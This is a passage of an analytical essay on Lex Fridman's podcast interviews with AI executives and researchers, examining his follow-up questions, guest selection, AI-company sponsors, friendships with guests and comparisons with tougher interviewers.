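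| **Hassabis, 2025** | The risk is "non-negligible" and needs ten times more research. | Is misuse or AI itself the greater worry? | How much does Google DeepMind spend on safety? | The company has given no more precise estimate. |
| **Huang, 2026** | AGI has arrived. | Could AI run a billion-dollar company? | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | Huang later said labs should not ship models they cannot control. |

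Fridman followed up with most of these guests, so the complaint that he simply lets people talk is too strong. But he usually stopped after one or two questions, and with the executives he tended to stop before asking about their own companies. Most of the questions he left out were about data a company held or what it would do under pressure.

Those omissions matter more than the ones in the interviews with Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, because only Amodei could say whether Anthropic would stop while its competitors carried on. Any researcher can publish an objection to Yudkowsky's argument, as Quintin Pope had done days before the episode.

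The last column benefits from hindsight, since Fridman could not have known about the Hugging Face break-in when he spoke to Altman or LeCun. But some of the best questions he didn't ask required only public information, such as the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman or Anthropic's admission about its safety tests.

### Why executives choose the show

McHugh describes a loop in which gentle treatment attracts famous guests, who bring in listeners, who in turn attract more famous guests. CJR argues that if leaders can reach more people on a friendly podcast, they have less reason to face serious questioning anywhere.

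People who arrange interviews for executives partly confirm this. Richard Edelman, who runs a large public relations firm, reports in *Tech Podcasters; The New Option for PR* that technology companies favour podcasters because they distrust traditional journalists. A journalist at a mainstream outlet told him that podcasters "don't ask tough questions", while admitting that podcasters and journalists compete for the same audience. But a public relations executive also told Edelman that Fridman's show is the one to pick for reaching engineers and "tech intellectuals", and an AI company that needs to hire engineers would want that audience even if the questions were harder.

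Masha Angelova, who used to book guests for networks including CNN, has noticed that executives now seem to prefer a longer conversation with a peer to a short television interview, according to Axios' *What Davos' CEO interviews signal about the future of media* (2026). Short interviews have weaknesses too, since Altman could hardly have explained in four minutes how early AGI and a slow takeoff fit together.

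Fridman's show has not completely replaced press interviews for Altman, Amodei and Huang. Edelman lists Altman among the guests of Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist. Amodei has given an interview to Bloomberg, and Huang to The New York Times.

The loop also depends on harder questions driving guests away. Altman came back a year after Fridman questioned him closely about OpenAI's capped profit, and Musk came back after they disagreed about driver monitoring. Neither exchange was hostile, so these cases show only that Fridman could have been somewhat tougher without losing his guests. If he became much tougher, executives would have other places to go. According to Axios, OpenAI has its own long-form podcast, which its executives take turns hosting.

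### Friendship with guests

Musk is the clearest example of Fridman's closeness to a guest. In July 2023, the two spent three hours practising mixed martial arts together, and Fridman posted photographs and praised Musk's strength and skill, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Tech bro podcasts are obsessed with alpha men*. The next month, Fridman said Musk was among the friends who had celebrated his birthday with him. Fridman interviewed Musk again that November.

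Fridman's questions to Musk about Tesla's safety became less probing between 2019 and 2021. Friendship is a plausible reason, but Musk had also got involved in many other things that Fridman wanted to discuss.

Fridman's connection to OpenAI was to its staff, and he at least mentioned it to Altman on the air, so listeners could take it into account. The Atlantic has complained that he lacks "even a thin veneer of journalistic detachment", but the complaint was about his interview with Trump and his friendship with Ivanka Trump and Jared Kushner.

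### Who gets invited

Fast Company Middle East reported that slightly less than 12% of the show's more than 400 guests by early 2024 were women, most of them scientists. The magazine argues that Fridman prefers men who build companies. This criticism applies to the whole show, and the AI guests would need to be counted separately.

The count below covers the best-known guests whose interviews were largely about AI, from Altman's first appearance in March 2023 to Huang's in March 2026. Each guest counts once. Guests who came mainly to talk about a company they run count as executives, and the rest are classified by their work or their argument. The count excludes programmers, market analysts and scientists from other fields, who mostly explained how the technology works.

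| Type of guest | Names | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Executives** | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Huang, Musk, Pichai, Aravind Srinivas of the AI search company Perplexity, Zuckerberg | 8 |
| **Safety researchers and advocates** | Askell, Olah, Tegmark, Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky | 5 |
| **Skeptics of catastrophic risk** | Andreessen, LeCun, Verdon | 3 |
| **Critics of hype or present harms** | None | 0 |

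Half of the 16 guests are executives, and Askell is the only woman. Two of the five safety researchers work for Anthropic and shared an episode with their chief executive, which leaves three who were independent of the leading AI companies. Some guests could be categorized differently. Verdon also runs a company, and LeCun is partly a critic of hype because he thinks people overrate language models, though he worked for Meta at the time.

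The empty last row is the most striking result. In 2019 Fridman interviewed Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell, who both doubted that existing methods would lead to human-like intelligence, and Michael Kearns, who studies how to make algorithms fair. He has apparently not had a comparable guest since ChatGPT was released. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote an influential 2021 paper on the harms of language models, do not appear to have been guests, and neither does Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*.

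This leaves out other questions. Yudkowsky and Altman disagree about whether AI will kill people, but they agree that it will become extremely powerful. Critics of hype dispute that, though the progress of the past two years has weakened their case. Critics of present harms ask who loses work, whose writing a company used without permission, and who is wrongly accused because of a faulty system. Those questions have become more pressing as more people use AI.

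Several people who could speak from experience about the dangers of AI have also apparently never been on the show, including Geoffrey Hinton, Helen Toner and Jan Leike. Toner and Leike could have given a different account of OpenAI from Altman's.

The imbalance did not improve in 2026. Judging by their titles, none of the 16 numbered episodes from 13 January to 10 November featured the head of a company that trains leading models or a researcher known for AI safety work. None appears to have been about the Hugging Face break-in or OpenAI's two pauses either.

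### Sponsors that sell AI

Companies that sell AI products help pay for the Lex Fridman Podcast. The show notes for the nine episodes from 481 to 489 list 53 sponsorships, counting each company once per episode. Eleven, about a fifth, came from four sellers of AI products: Perplexity, the customer-service agent Fin, the code-review tool CodeRabbit and the agent builder Lindy. Seven of the nine episodes had at least one of these four as a sponsor. The oil company Chevron also advertised energy for data centres on two of the nine. None of these episodes was mainly about AI, and the guests included a historian of drug use in Nazi Germany. Later in 2026, a company that measures businesses' adoption of AI sponsored the episode on the Vikings, according to the episode's notes on Xiaoyuzhou FM, a Chinese podcast platform.

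Some sponsors have links to guests. Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, was a guest in June 2024, and his company sponsored episodes 488 and 489 about a year and a half later. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, sponsored all nine episodes. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson joined Shopify's board in 2024, and *Ladybird browser gets a surprise shoutout on Lex Fridman’s podcast with DHH* (Cubbins, 2026) discusses his then-recent appearance on the podcast. These links are not evidence that a sponsor bought an interview. Fridman had good reason to invite Hansson anyway, because he created a widely used programming framework.

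OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia did not sponsor any of those nine episodes, so Fridman took no advertising money for them from the companies whose leaders he questions about catastrophe. His AI sponsors could still influence him more generally, because they do better if the public is enthusiastic about AI. CJR describes his advertisements as personal endorsements of things he loves or says he loves. How much he earns from them is unknown.

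The Australian university UTS (2026) published an article on whether podcasters who cover current affairs should disclose who funds them and how they ensure accuracy. Fridman already names his advertisers, and in 2019 he also explained his independence from Tesla to listeners. He could make a similar statement in half a minute at the start of every interview with an AI executive.

### The case for letting guests talk

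Bhaskar Sunkara, the president of The Nation and a former guest, defended Fridman's method to CJR. He said that people reveal their worldview when they speak at length on their own terms, and that this is as valuable as a combative interview. He also thinks critics underestimate listeners, who can hear a guest out without being "convinced by the last person they listen to".

PJ Media's *Critiquing the Commentators* (2024) makes a similar case from the political right, arguing that audiences often learn more from a guest who can speak without interruption than from one the host treats like a lying witness. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel-winning physicist at MIT, told the Boston Globe that Fridman works at a "higher intellectual level" than many science journalists. The entry *Lex Fridman Podcast* in an online guide to technology podcasts praises the AI interviews for letting guests think out loud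 but advises listeners to skip the political ones.

That advice matches the evidence fairly well. Olah's account of superposition and LeCun's of world models needed time and a host who could follow them. Letting a researcher finish an explanation carries little risk when other researchers can check it. The argument for letting guests finish is weaker when a chief executive describes his own company's intentions, because hardly anyone outside the company can check them.

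Fridman mainly cites his preparation and his refusal to take sides in his defence. In a post reproduced by the admiring blog Conversational Leadership, he says that people online want him to "pick a side" and be outraged, and that he would rather explore ideas calmly. After another wave of criticism in 2026, he wrote that he sometimes does more than 100 hours of research for a conversation, according to The Deep Dive. He said he avoids being too combative during the interview.

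In the same post, Fridman apologized, writing "I'm a flawed human" and promising to do better while continuing to interview world leaders. The Deep Dive observed that he did not name a specific mistake or retract anything. Supporters took the post as proof of his sincerity, and Musk replied with a heart. Critics accused him of retreating into talk of love and humility. The apology, like most of the press criticism, concerned his political interviews, so it does not show whether he thinks he was too easy on AI companies.

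Fridman's preparation shows in the AI episodes, as when he read to Yampolskiy from a technical paper. He seems to prepare more on guests' ideas than on their companies' records, which would explain how he could study for many hours and still miss Anthropic's published admission about its tests.

Another defence is that relaxed guests say things that others can hold against them later. Altman's concession about his board, Musk's self-driving forecast and Amodei's date for powerful AI are all in public, searchable transcripts. Even McHugh accepts that listeners can gain some insights from the show.

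The interviews are useful as a record only if someone goes back to them. Fridman was in the best position to do so, since Musk, Altman, LeCun and Hassabis all returned, but he didn't ask Musk about the failed forecast or Hassabis about his change of mind on releasing language models. He also made the record less reliable by trimming quotations from Altman and Amodei for the previews that open their episodes.

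A fair comparison would also include ordinary technology reporters, not only the best ones. In an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, distributed by The Nation (2026), the reporter Karl Bode discusses how technology journalists irresponsibly promote chief executives. An ordinary product-launch interview may be shorter than one of Fridman's and no tougher.

### The same executives with other interviewers

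Amodei discussed his reasons for leaving OpenAI with both Fridman and Emily Chang of Bloomberg, which allows a fairly direct comparison. He was vague with Fridman but spoke of distrust and dishonesty to Chang, whose interview was much more informative on this point. However, Chang's interview came 19 months later, when OpenAI and Anthropic had become fiercer rivals, so Amodei may have become more willing to talk.

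He had also given another podcaster a probability of catastrophe on a similar programme, but Fridman did not get one because he did not ask for it.

Huang's case is similar. Fridman let the subject of harm drop, but Huang promised in his interview with Ezra Klein that Nvidia would refuse to supply certain AI systems. Reporters can now check whether Nvidia keeps that promise. Klein had the advantage of interviewing him after the Hugging Face break-in, when the subject was harder to avoid.

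None of these answers required a hostile interviewer. Current Affairs cites as a model the British broadcaster Jeremy Paxman, who once put the same question to a politician 12 times in 90 seconds. That method exposes evasion well, but it would have been a poor way to learn how Amodei's safety levels worked. Fridman could keep his manner and three-hour format and add a few questions about what the guest's company has promised and done.

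### What listeners take away

Robinson and Sunkara disagree about the audience as well as the interviewer. Robinson thinks listeners may not recognise propaganda, while Sunkara trusts them to judge for themselves. Neither cites an experiment in CJR's profile, though the profile does include survey results. In a Gallup poll, 31% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were confident that news organisations report accurately and fairly, and a Pew study found that more than half of young Americans mainly get their news from social media. These figures help to explain why such podcasts have large audiences, but they don't measure how an interview affects listeners' beliefs.

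Anecdotes support both the criticism and the defence. After Fridman's interview with Ivanka Trump, one viewer commented that the media had distorted her into someone she "clearly is NOT". That viewer had accepted her presentation of herself, but may have liked her already. Current Affairs describes an extremely soft interview with Netanyahu by the Nelk Boys, a pair of Canadian pranksters. Their own followers noticed the missing questions without help from a journalist and condemned them for it, and one of the hosts said he wished he had gone at Netanyahu harder.

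They could do so because the war in Gaza was in the news every day. Few people who follow Fridman for history or martial arts know what Anthropic promised in 2023 or what OpenAI's board said about Altman. They are much less likely to notice when Fridman leaves those things out, so Sunkara's trust in listeners is probably less justified for AI than for politics.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by playing one group Amodei's account of Anthropic's safety policy as Fridman released it, and giving another group the same account followed by the company's admission about its tests. If both groups trusted the policy equally, the missing question would matter less than the critics think.
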